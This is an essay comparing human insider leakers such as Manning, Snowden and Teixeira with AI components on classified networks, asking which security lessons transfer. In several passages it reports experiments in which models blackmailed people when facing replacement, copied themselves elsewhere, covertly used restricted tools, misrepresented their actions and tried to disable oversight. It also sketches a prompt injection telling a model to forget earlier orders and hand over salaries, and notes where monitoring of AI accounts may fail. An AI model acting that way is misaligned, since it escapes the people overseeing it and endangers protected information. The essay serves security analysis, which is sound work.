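# Where human insider leak cases fail as analogies for embedded AI components

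## Human leakers and AI components: what is being compared

An insider is a person or system that an organisation has authorised to use its information or networks. Until recently, the insiders who worried governments were people. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, for example, each had permission to use classified US networks and passed on what they found there. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are now adding AI components to such networks. An AI component is an AI model that sits inside an organisation's software and can read its data or act on its systems. People who plan security for these components often reason from the old leaks, since a model with a login can open secret files much as Manning could. It is less clear whether the lessons of those leaks still hold when the insider is software, and the answer may well differ from one lesson to the next.

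Most official definitions of an insider cover only people. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, that most US insider rules also refer to "a person", because the rules date from a time when only humans could be insiders. Official definitions have never required malice, however. CISA's examples of insider threats include an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

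A leak is the deliberate passing of protected information to someone not authorised to have it, while a spill is an accidental release. Government sources use both words inconsistently. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Unauthorized Disclosure Classified Material*, a training text, reserves "leak" for deliberate disclosures to the media, which would leave out Teixeira, who posted to a chat group. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Leaks Spillage Job Aid* defines a spill as a kind of leak in which information moves to a lower level of protection. Distinguishing a leak from a spill depends on whether the act was deliberate, which is far harder to establish for a model than for a person.

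### How a person gets access

A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may be trusted with classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a US agency must first decide that a job requires classified access and then sponsor the candidate, who cannot apply independently. The candidate fills in an application describing their past, investigators check it, and officials at the sponsoring agency decide whether the findings point to loyalty, honesty and sound judgement. In fiscal year 2019, the fastest 90% of top secret cases took an average of 172 days. Checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance, and automated record searches are gradually replacing the investigations previously repeated every few years.

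Clearances come in three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how much damage a disclosure would do. Information about intelligence sources and methods has extra restrictions.

A security clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. Under the US Justice Department's rule, eCFR's *Access to classified information*, the person must be eligible, have a need to know and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Need to know means that a cleared person may see only what the job requires. This limit matters because about 1.38 million people held top secret clearances in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, and no one intends each of them to read everything at that level.

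The last step is logging in to a network, and discussions of leaks often mention three US military ones. NIPRNet carries unclassified but sensitive traffic and connects to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and *Network Services (NS)*, an older fact sheet from the Defense Information Systems Agency, describes it as the Defense Department's largest command-and-control data network. JWICS carries top secret material, mainly intelligence.

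A user can have a login to a classified network without a need to know everything on it. The network checks who the user is, but people have mostly had to judge whether the user's job requires a particular document. In *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the report on Teixeira's unit, the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force found that some staff believed a clearance and a JWICS login entitled them to read whatever they could find there.

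All three of the leakers had come in by this route.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. Most of them came from SIPRNet.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied a large number of the agency's files and gave them to journalists. Many of the files described secret programmes for collecting phone and internet communications.

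In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had used his access to JWICS to read intelligence reports and had been posting their contents on Discord since about February 2022.

### How an AI component gets access

Software gets a security assessment instead of a background investigation. Before a program runs on a US government network, an official reviews the assessment and accepts in writing the risk of running it, a decision called an "authorisation to operate". The assessment covers things like how the program stores data, which connections it opens and what flaws testers found. One authorisation covers the whole system, however many people use it. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has already let models onto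 classified networks this way.

An approved component still needs an account before it can read anything. One option is a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. An administrator creates the account, gives the software a secret key and sets what the account can access. The other option is delegated credentials, where the software uses a person's own login or access token to act in that person's name. Typically, an analyst signs in, an identity server issues a token (a short piece of signed data specifying what its holder may do), and the component presents the token with each request to a file store. The file store then responds as it would to the analyst.

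Whether a component uses delegated credentials or a service account affects what it can see. With delegated credentials, it can access at most what its current user can. A service account has fixed access, which may be wider than any single user's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. Someone with few access rights may then get such a program to fetch what they could not open themselves, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. The usual remedy is least privilege, the software version of need to know, which limits an account to what its task requires.

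Least privilege is much harder to apply to an AI agent than to a program that does one thing. An agent is an AI component that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, without a person approving each step. A component that summarises a document when somebody presses a button needs only that document. An agent told to prepare a briefing on a foreign port might search several databases, follow up a name it found in one of them, write some code to sort the results and email a draft to the analyst. No administrator could have listed the files it would need beforehand. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity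 of material after an agent has combined it, and whether the user has a right to the combined answer. Combined material is a problem with human staff too, and DISA's job aid tells them to be aware that people can compile unclassified information.

Only one of the Justice Department's three conditions, need to know, has a clear counterpart in software. An AI component has no personal history of the kind investigators check, and it cannot sign a nondisclosure agreement that would expose it to prosecution.

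### When a lesson transfers

An argument from analogy takes something known about one case and extends it to a similar case. Arguments about leaks usually say that a measure that would have stopped Manning will also stop an AI component, because both have authorised access. This leaves out why the measure works on people. If it limits what an account can open, the inference holds, because the component also depends on an account. But if it works because a person has a career to lose or has to walk past a guard, shared access doesn't support the inference, however many other resemblances there are. A disanalogy is a difference that makes such an inference fail.

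So a lesson transfers only if the feature that made it true of the person is also present in the machine.

A rule against carrying discs out of a building makes sense as a response to Manning, who copied files onto discs. It assumes that secrets leave on discs that somebody carries through a door. Teixeira used methods the rule does not cover. He first retyped what he read and later took paper documents home to photograph, according to the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force. The assumption fails altogether for an AI component, because anything it leaks leaves as text in an answer, an email or a request to an outside tool. It could pass on an entire database without breaking the rule.

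The rule is still useful in a more general form, which is to know every route by which information can leave and to watch those routes. This applies to software as much as to people, because in both cases information needs a route out. Applying it to AI components means finding the new routes, some of which are easy to miss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the tools an agent uses may operate outside the part of the system that its operators monitor.

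Other lessons apply unchanged to AI components. Taking a file off a network protects it from any person or program that can reach only that network, because they cannot leak what they cannot access.

The same guidance advises organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are IT systems, but also warns that governance mechanisms for human actors do not always carry over to agents. These can both be right, because existing frameworks contain some rules about accounts and others about people, and there is no reason to expect both kinds to transfer equally well.

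The test starts from lessons about human leakers such as Manning and Snowden, so it cannot reveal a weakness that people lack. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model carries them out when it reads them. A clerk might fall for a forged order, but would not normally obey a sentence just because it appeared in a document.

### Six points of comparison

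Most lessons from past leaks depend on at least one of six features of the human leaker. Deciding whether an AI component shares these features requires testing each one against the relevant evidence from leak investigations, personnel records, system documents, experiments on models and incidents with deployed agents.

1. How many places the insider reaches at once. A person works at one desk, usually in one unit. The same model can serve many offices in parallel, in which case a fault in the model may be present in all of them.
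2. How fast the insider retrieves and reads material. Manning could copy files in bulk but could never have read them all. A model can work through text far faster than an analyst, though its account and its tools may slow it down.
3. What permissions the account carries. This is the point on which people and software look most alike, since an administrator can give either of them too much.
4. Whether anyone screened the insider. A clearance is a judgement about one person's character and history, while an authorisation to operate is a judgement about a system's security. Testing a model's behaviour might fill the gap, if the tests predict what the model does later.
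5. Whether there is a motive. Investigators of human leaks look for grievances, debts or convictions. A model may have nothing of the kind and still disclose secrets, through a mistake, on an attacker's instructions, or through misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and operators did not intend.
6. Whether colleagues can notice. In September 2022 a member of Teixeira's unit saw him writing on a post-it note while he viewed intelligence products. Nobody sits beside an AI component, though it may leave a fuller written record of its actions than a person does.

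The six points also affect one another. Reading fast does little harm if the account can open only four files. A model with no motive of its own may still be dangerous if it has broad permissions and an outsider can give it instructions.

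## The argument that an AI component is an insider

The argument that an AI component is an insider does not depend on its motives. Under the official US definitions, as Pistillo and colleagues summarise them, an insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other resources and takes an action that can damage national security, intentionally or not. An AI component meets the access condition once an administrator gives it an account, and the US military has already put models on classified networks. For the damaging action, Pistillo and colleagues match things that models have done in experiments to categories in the existing rules. If a model secretly reported its operator's conduct to an outsider, and the report contained classified material, that could be a leak. Tampering with a task could be sabotage. Copying the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained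 model) to another machine might even count as theft of government property, and a plain mistake could cause a spill. They conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by humans.

Much of the argument's strength comes from not depending on the insider's state of mind. If an agency's war plans appear on a public website, the agency has lost their secrecy whether an analyst posted them out of conviction or a model misread an instruction and emailed them to the wrong address. The US *National Insider Threat Policy*, which has applied to federal agencies since 2012, already takes this view of people and covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". It would be odd to cover a clerk's accidental leak but not the same leak by a program doing the clerk's job.

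The evidence for the damaging action is weaker than the evidence for access. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test may not do so in deployment, and they base their argument on what models can do. They also overstate their result at the end, where they write that the models themselves have become indistinguishable from human personnel, rather than just the risk. Two things can threaten the same loss without having anything else in common, as a burst pipe and a burglar can both leave an archive without its files.

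### Rules written for people

Pistillo and colleagues argue that because the rules refer to persons, the programmes built on them may miss AI models altogether, which they call a coverage gap. Several requirements of the 2012 policy make no sense for software. Agencies must draw on foreign travel reports, financial disclosures and polygraph results, train all cleared employees to recognise suspicious behaviour, and have those employees sign an agreement accepting that their network activity is subject to monitoring. But the policy also requires agencies to monitor user activity on all classified networks, and an agency could probably apply that requirement to a component's account without rewording it.

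The memorandum then suggests that AI models may be a greater risk than human staff, because programmes to catch human insiders are already running. That doesn't follow. Without a similar programme for models, their risk is uncontrolled, but its size also depends on how often they do damage, which the memorandum doesn't estimate.

Two US agencies issued insider threat guidance in 2026 that does not treat AI systems as possible insiders. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), sent to contractors in May, sets out the minimum standards for their insider threat programmes. It deals with cleared employees throughout and never mentions AI. On 9 September, CISA revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's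 *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that this omits the risk from AI systems themselves, and quotes Rex Booth, security chief at the software firm SailPoint, who already counts AI agents inside a company as insiders.

In October the government did address misbehaving agents, though under the heading of incident response. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that three agencies, including CISA, had published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from such incidents.

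### Nine variables from personnel security

In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, compare human and AI insiders. They define an insider as a person whose conduct breaks an organisation's trust and could harm it. This is narrower than the official definitions because it excludes employees who never betray that trust. The definition fits AI, they write, if "person" is replaced with "entity". They also describe nine variables on which insiders differ. Martin and Mercer accept that the causes of behaviour may be quite different in people and machines, but argue that methods from personnel security may still apply to AI.

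Access carries over most directly from human insiders to AI components. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems may have more of it than staff, because organisations use them to process large volumes of data. Employees tend to gather permissions as they change jobs, since nobody cancels the old ones, and some insiders, including Snowden, deliberately extend their access. An AI component might do the same by telling a systems manager, who has probably received genuine requests of this kind before, that it cannot finish its work without access to another database.

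Their list includes competence, meaning the skill to do harm, but they hardly discuss it. They may have had limits to AI competence in mind in early 2025, but Pistillo and colleagues can already cite a 2026 experiment on models that hack other machines and copy themselves onto them.

Martin and Mercer treat external influence and vulnerability as separate variables, though for a model they are nearly the same. To recruit an official, a foreign intelligence service has to find one with a weakness and exploit it. With a model, a prompt injection may be enough, such as an instruction to forget earlier orders and hand over the managers' salaries. Martin and Mercer think both variables apply to AI, but through different and less well understood mechanisms. They add that training a model to follow instructions tends to make it easier to manipulate, so a quality that employers like in staff is a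 weakness in a model. However, a model can be questioned without a break, and they think testers with enough resources might evaluate one in a day, whereas a top secret clearance takes months.

They expect an AI insider to be harder to detect than a human one because it works faster, its training data probably includes every published insider case, and its strangeness makes its behaviour hard to read. But they also write that covertness implies deception and deception implies some intention, and they deny that the models of the time had any intention to deceive. On that account, those models could not have been covert. The points about speed and strangeness still hold, because a harmful action may escape notice without deceit if it is one of ten thousand that hour or if no investigator has seen anything like it.

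Martin and Mercer write that most known human insiders turn harmful after they join, while deliberate infiltration is less common. Either could happen with an AI component. A hostile state might arrange for an organisation to acquire a compromised model, or a sound model might go wrong later because of new data, tampering or well-meant changes to its prompts. Martin and Mercer see no obvious counterpart to the employee who turns on an organisation just before leaving, since a model that is not self-aware is unlikely to become hostile because somebody is about to switch it off. Experiments from later in 2025, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, count against this. In them, models resorted to blackmail, in some cases after learning that they were going to be replaced. Martin and Mercer also doubt that a system could do harm after its removal, but a model that had first copied itself elsewhere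 could.

An AI component also goes through an update phase, which has no equivalent for an employee. Its developer can replace the model behind the same account overnight, and according to the paper, updates may get less scrutiny than the original deployment.

Unlike a human insider, an AI system currently has little ability to attack people or wreck equipment directly, although robots are narrowing this difference. It matters less for leaks than for most other insider crimes, because software can send secrets that are stored on a network.

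Accountability is the other variable that carries over poorly. A person who leaks may go to prison. Martin and Mercer think it unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable, and note that there is no agreement on who should answer for it instead.

### The dispute over intention

That leaves intentionality, the part of their account that has dated most and is still disputed. They say a human insider acts intentionally by knowingly doing something illicit and potentially harmful. They look for a model's intention mainly in its design and prompts, which usually leads back to a person, such as a contractor who hides a backdoor in the system or an employee who uses it to fake customer complaints. They allow that harmful behaviour might emerge without anyone planning it, but they hold that misleading answers from the models of early 2025 were not a sign of scheming, because those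 models lacked consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. Three months earlier, the same two authors had written in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that researchers had found some models already capable of scheming.

Experiments, some of them later than the paper, have settled part of this. Pistillo and colleagues cite models that covertly used restricted tools, misrepresented what they had done and tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them. A security officer can reasonably call that scheming without knowing whether the model experiences anything. People still dispute whether models are conscious and whether such behaviour reflects a goal or repeats patterns from the training data. Network defenders can leave the question of consciousness open, but they need to know whether a model pursues an aim persistently,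 because a model that does will look for another way out when they block one.

Two surveys of AI agents and security draw different conclusions about the analogy. One, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), describes an agent that acquires a slightly wrong goal in training, passes every safety test and diverges from its intended behaviour only in deployment. It calls the comparison with human insiders "precise" because, in its view, the most dangerous people are those who have sincerely absorbed a distorted version of their organisation's goals. Martin and Mercer instead think the insiders who can do most harm are those working for a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence agency. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because it defines the agent as one that behaves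 correctly under testing. It does not establish whether many real agents fit that definition.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy. It contrasts them with people, whose threat depends on motivation and whose attention is limited. On this view, an agent does damage through the same planning ability that makes it useful, so an investigator would not find the cause by looking for a grievance.

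### Insider and outsider at once

The word "insider" may be too narrow. Organisations usually protect themselves from outsiders and insiders in different ways. A bank holds each of its millions of customers to fixed, automatic limits, so that nothing a customer types into the app can open somebody else's account. Its engineers need much wider access, but they are few enough to check one another's work.

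*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents combine the difficulties of both groups. An agent has an insider's broad access, and agents can act in such numbers that they overwhelm safeguards that depend on human labour. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions works because two people know different things and seldom make the same mistake together, but two agents trained on similar data may share a blind spot or fall for the same planted instruction. In some respects agents are weaker than human insiders. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent cannot plug in a USB device, follow somebody through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps.

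Several of these authors work for firms that sell AI security services, which is a reason to discount their urgency more than their argument about numbers. But that argument applies only to components that need wide access. A tool that summarises whatever document the user has open can work within fixed limits, as the bank's customers do, and an agency can treat it much like an outsider. Limits that tight would make an agent that carries out long tasks less useful, because people would have to do much of its work. How much of the hybrid problem an agency faces therefore depends partly on what it installs.

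### A shared definition without shared safeguards

A definition of insider risk groups events by the harm they do, but a safeguard has to act on the cause of that harm. Investigators can't run a background check on a model, even if it is classed as an insider, because it has no personal history to check.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* when they drafted a safety case for an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They started from one by Google DeepMind, part of which rested on the assumption that oversight works as well on an AI as on people. If that were so, the checks that stop all but the stealthiest human saboteurs would also stop any AI less stealthy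 than they are.

Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption because it lacked evidence. An AI differs from employees in speed and output, has more opportunities to act, and may use methods that no person would. Their argument then relied more on stricter checks on the code and physical controls on the robots. The exercise shows that people who needed the equivalence for a safety argument could not find evidence for it. It cannot show that ordinary oversight would fail against a real agent, because the company is fictional and the case is a draft.

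The same authors compared their draft with insider-risk guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority and found dangers they had neglected. The draft had little about the disclosure of commercial secrets, and nothing about an AI that influences employees or helps an outsider get into the company's systems. The guidance was less useful on motive. It lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for harmful behaviour, while the authors assume that the agent is misaligned and rely on controls to catch or contain what it does. An employer could hardly run an office by assuming that everyone in it is a saboteur, but a company can assume the same of an AI agent as a precaution, without having to prove the agent's motives.

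Martin and Mercer's table of human safeguards and their AI counterparts raises similar doubts. They concede that none of the usual checks on a job applicant would map directly onto an AI, but think that most later measures would. Some of those later measures share little more than a name with their human versions. Disciplinary action becomes decommissioning, and awareness training goes to the people who use the system. Deterrent warnings would instead have to reach outsiders who might try to manipulate the AI. Access controls and automated monitoring transfer much better because they act on accounts and the traffic those accounts produce.

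Pistillo and colleagues recommend adapting established measures for AI. The measures they mention for people include engaging with an employee who seems to be heading towards a harmful act. Their list for AI consists of adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and control measures, and does not include talking to the model.

Someone who accepts all this can reply that the definition still matters because it determines who is responsible for the problem. Under the 2012 policy, the head of each agency is ultimately responsible for its insider threat programme and must appoint a senior official to run it. That official's staff can draw on network logs, personnel files and counterintelligence reports. DCSA also requires contractors to appoint such an official, who must be a US citizen with a clearance as high as the facility's. If an AI component counts as an insider, this official has to collect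 the warning signs about it and act on them. Otherwise, the closest there is to a responsible person may be whoever authorised the system to operate, possibly several updates ago. The October practices for rogue agents are voluntary, so they do not settle who is responsible.

The reply is a good argument for making an official responsible for AI components, but it does not explain how to oversee them. The 2012 policy requires programme staff to have training in counterintelligence, privacy law and the referral of cases to the FBI, none of which would help them judge a model's behaviour. Most of its other standards apply to cleared employees, so a wider definition of "insider" would put AI components under the official's authority but leave few rules to apply to them. Agencies would still have to decide what counts as a warning sign in a model and which behaviours should disqualify it from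 access. Pistillo and colleagues ask for a list of such disqualifying behaviours, which agencies cannot simply copy from the guidelines for judging people.

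## What investigations of past leaks found

Investigators have reconstructed four large US leaks in enough detail to test the comparison with AI components. These are the leaks by Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, and the 2016 theft of CIA hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published the next year as "Vault 7". The evidence in each case covers what the insider's login could reach, how the insider gathered the material and got it out of the building, and who noticed. The quality of that evidence varies. Lawyers cross-examined witnesses against Manning, whereas much of the official account of Snowden's methods is still secret.

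### Manning and the diplomatic cables

Manning's job at a base east of Baghdad was to search classified databases. The journalist Alexa O'Brien transcribed Manning's statement to her court-martial in the courtroom (*Transcript*, 2013). In it, Manning described having unlimited access to two military databases on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She said her superiors expected analysts to look widely because that was how they found connections other people missed.

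The State Department's cables were on a separate database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. The department set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with money from the Defense Department, so that soldiers in the field could use embassy reports. Charlie Wisecarver, who had overseen the project, testified that anyone who could get onto SIPRNet could open the database by default, according to Fuller's (2013) report for Manning's support network, *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables*. HuffPost put the number of people with this access at a reported 2.5 million. The department kept top secret cables and a few restricted categories off the database, but otherwise relied on the military to vet users and prevent abuse.

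The firewall in front of the database checked only the address of the computer asking to connect. Gerald Mundy, who had managed the department's firewalls, explained this in a *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), a written statement both sides accepted in place of live testimony. He found no evidence that Manning had used any tool to get past it. She had permission to connect, as every SIPRNet user did.

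Manning also had instructions to read the cables. In late December 2009, Captain Steven Lim emailed the whole section a link to them and told analysts to use them in their work. She read nearly all the cables about Iraq, then started on others that made her curious. One of these, about a banking dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, became the first cable she leaked, in February 2010.

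No one decided that an analyst in Baghdad needed to read about Icelandic banks. The State Department had left such decisions to the military. Frontline's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* (2013) reports that the military had no rule against browsing SIPRNet in idle hours. An AI component with the same login would have had the same reach, since the database checked only which network a user came from. Limiting the account to cables about Iraq would have protected most of the collection from both the analyst and the AI, but it would also have made them less useful to officers who wanted a wide search.

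Manning copied the cables with wget, a free program that automatically downloads a list of web pages. She had fetched it from the unclassified network and carried it across on a disc. According to O'Brien's *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013* (2013), David Shaver, the Army's lead forensic examiner, agreed under cross-examination that wget is not a hacking program and needs no administrator rights. Prosecutors charged Manning with breaking a regulation by installing it, but the defence drew out testimony that no specific rule prohibited running such programs from the desktop. O'Brien's *Witness* notes that Shaver dated her first use of wget to early March 2010, which fits Manning's own account that she first used it on 7 March to collect files on Guantanamo detainees.

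Manning's computer downloaded the cables in the background from 28 March to 9 April 2010, while she did her daily work. WikiLeaks received 251,287 cables, which averages about 19,300 a day over 13 days, or one every four and a half seconds if the machine ran day and night. Some days were probably much busier than the average. Fuller reports that Shaver found 149,000 transmissions between her computer and the database in a single day, though the defence pointed out that some could have been failed attempts.

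Manning took the material out on rewritable CDs. O'Brien's *Transcript* of a pretrial hearing in December 2011 records that the Army had disabled the USB ports on her two classified computers but not the disc burners. The unit needed the burners because its computers often crashed in the heat and dust, and analysts kept copies on disc so they could keep working. Manning had made such a copy of the military's reports from both wars, labelled it and left it in the conference room. She said she meant it only as a backup at the time. On 8 January 2010 she put the disc in her trouser pocket, took it to her quarters, copied it onto her own laptop and returned it at the start of her next shift. She carried the cables out on 10 April, also on a disc, and uploaded them to WikiLeaks from her own computer.

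The people around Manning saw little of this. Her roommate, Eric Baker, sometimes woke at night and found her at her computer, but he never saw the screen. The two barely spoke, because he had told her it was best if they didn't.

Several systems recorded her activity. The State Department's firewall logged every connection. Intelink, a search engine for SIPRNet, logged each user's search terms, the results they opened, and whether the request came from a web browser or from wget. Intelink's logs could not show whether anybody had read a page, and Shaver found significant gaps in a third set of logs, which covered network traffic. Still, once investigators asked for the logs, they could reconstruct much of what she had done. Mundy's staff had been looking at the firewall logs every day, but to check that the system was working as intended, not whether a user was copying the whole database.

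One query came close to identifying Manning 11 days before she began downloading the diplomatic cables. In March 2010 the Army Counterintelligence Center learned that somebody had leaked one of its reports, a 2008 study of WikiLeaks. On 17 March Peter Artale, a web developer there, listed every visit to the report's web page. His statement appears in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013), an unofficial transcript of the trial. The list included four visits from Manning's two computers, the latest ten days earlier. Artale had written the software to find out which reports were popular, and he did not know whose computers the addresses belonged to. He emailed the list to his superiors, and it went to investigators only after they contacted the office.

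The list covered every visitor to a page that SIPRNet users were free to open, so somebody would have had to follow up each address to identify Manning. She lost access to the secure workroom in May because she had punched a colleague, Jihrleah Showman, who described the incident in testimony that O'Brien published in *Transcript*. The Army's criminal investigation started with an emailed tip about a possible leak by an intelligence analyst.

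Logs like these would work just as well on an AI component's account. They might work better, because two soldiers had shared one of Manning's computers and its address alone could not show which of them was using it. In 2010, no person or program was reading the logs for signs of misuse while the download was still running.

### Snowden and the systems administrator's privileges

In 2012 Snowden was a contract systems administrator at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. His work included moving large numbers of files between servers, and his privileges gave him access to areas closed to ordinary users, including other employees' personal network drives. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016, House Report 114-891). By the committee's count, he removed more than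 1.5 million classified documents.

According to the committee, Snowden started downloading material on 12 July 2012 with wget and a similar program called DownThemAll. Both were already on the agency's classified networks for administrators to use. He gave the programs lists of web addresses and, where pages were numbered in order, wrote short scripts to generate the lists. He then used his privileges to search colleagues' drives and copied what interested him. He also asked several colleagues for their security credentials to get material that his own account could not open. One of these colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned. The committee judged that none of these methods took advanced computer skills.

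Organisations train staff never to lend their logins, and Snowden had to mislead his colleagues to get theirs. An AI component that works with delegated credentials routinely receives them from every user. Because the component is designed to work this way, an organisation cannot tell people to stop lending their credentials and has to limit what those credentials allow.

The committee redacted much of its explanation of how the files left the network. Snowden first gathered them on his own network drive. In late August 2012 he asked for a "thin-on-thick" workstation, a physical desktop computer used only to run a virtual one hosted on a server. The agency logged everything users did on ordinary desktop machines, and its controls would alert security staff if somebody tried to take data off the network. The committee describes the thin-on-thick workstation as a loophole, and found no evidence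 that the agency had known of it. Snowden apparently moved the files to removable media. In March 2013 he took an analyst's job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The job gave him access to more documents but not to a thin-on-thick workstation, so he drove twenty minutes to his old desk after hours to get the new files out. He flew to Hong Kong that May.

The first stage, in which Snowden copied files from one part of the network to another, set off no alarm. The agency had alerts for abnormal traffic, but his job was to move a lot of data, so his traffic was not abnormal. One fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was far fuller than most people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden replied that he was downloading software patches, a task he might well have had. The committee mentions no further questions.

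Alerts based on volume seem likely to fail in the same way with many AI components. An organisation that installs one to search and summarise a large archive expects it to open thousands of files, and may not know how many would be abnormal. The colleague's question is harder to replace. He knew the job well enough to find a full drive odd, but he didn't know it well enough, or perhaps wasn't suspicious enough, to check the answer against the drive's contents. Someone who asks an AI component why it opened a file may also get a plausible answer, and would need to check it, which the colleague didn't do.

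The committee's account warrants caution. Its staff did not interview Snowden or, to avoid disturbing a future prosecution, his colleagues and supervisors. They spoke instead to intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The story of the full drive is therefore at least third-hand, and a small change in the retelling could change whether the colleague seems suspicious or merely curious.

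Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received Snowden's files, attacked the committee's earlier *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) in an article for The Century Foundation. Most of his objections concern Snowden's character. For example, the committee had written that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school degree. Gellman had seen the official record and could give the diploma's number. He also disputed the 1.5 million figure. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, had said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had spoken of assuming that Snowden took everything he could reach.

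The Intercept, two of whose founders also received Snowden's files, reported that Snowden dismissed the full report as filled with obvious falsehoods, and that it included some of the contrary evidence missing from the summary. Both outlets have an interest in Snowden's reputation, as the committee had in the agency's, but the diploma is a matter of record, and the error suggests that the committee was careless where it wanted to discredit him.

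The dispute is mainly about how many documents Snowden took. If 1.5 million is right, he averaged about 4,800 a day between July 2012 and his departure in May 2013. If that figure instead counts the documents he could have taken, the rate was lower by an unknown amount. Neither Gellman's article nor The Intercept's disputes that he used automated downloading or his administrator's privileges, and those facts matter most for a comparison with software.

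### Teixeira and the people who saw him

Teixeira's case is the best evidence on the role of colleagues, because several of them saw him viewing intelligence. The login he used to maintain JWICS, a classified network, also gave him access to the intelligence on it, which the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force pointed out he did not need for that work.

The unit's leaders made it even easier for staff to confuse access with need to know by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings. The effort, known as "know your why", was meant to help technicians understand why the network mattered. The Inspector General judged it improper. It gave the technicians more classified detail than they needed and made it awkward for anyone to ask why a technician was interested in intelligence.

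Part of the confusion came from the rules themselves. A 1995 presidential order defines need to know as a decision that the holder of information makes about a person who wants it. This makes sense when a reader has to ask a clerk for documents kept in a safe, but on JWICS nobody had to ask. The Inspector General concluded that the older approach no longer works with so much material in digital form, and noted that the rules for the most sensitive intelligence already give readers a duty too, to acquire only what their work requires. However, that duty depends on the reader's honesty, and Teixeira ignored it. For an AI component, such a duty amounts to a line in its instructions, while a limit on its account would not depend on whether it follows them.

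Teixeira gathered material more slowly than Manning and Snowden did. In *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, describes hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his duties. After he switched from retyping text to photographing printed pages at home, he posted images of hundreds of documents. Prosecutors date the first disclosures to around January 2022, a month earlier than the FBI assessment in the Inspector General's report.

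Printing was easy because he worked nights. When the unit had no intelligence mission to run, a crew of three were the only people in the secure building. Their main job was to watch the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones, and one of them might spend hours alone in another part of the building. There were no controls to monitor what people printed, and the Inspector General found that anyone on the shift could have printed large amounts from JWICS without detection.

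His colleagues nevertheless noticed him four times:

- In July or August 2022, somebody saw him looking at intelligence on top secret websites. They told his supervisor, who put nothing in writing.
- On 15 September a member of the unit saw him write on a post-it note while he was viewing intelligence. Superiors told him to shred the note and to stop research for which he had no need to know. They wrote a memorandum, but nobody checked what was on the note or whether he had shredded it.
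- On 25 October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some with what seemed to be top secret information. When leaders challenged him, he said that it was also available from public sources, which they did not believe. They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a second memorandum.
- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. This time senior members of the squadron discussed it and told security officials, but in a much milder version and without the memorandums.

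The FBI arrested him ten weeks later.

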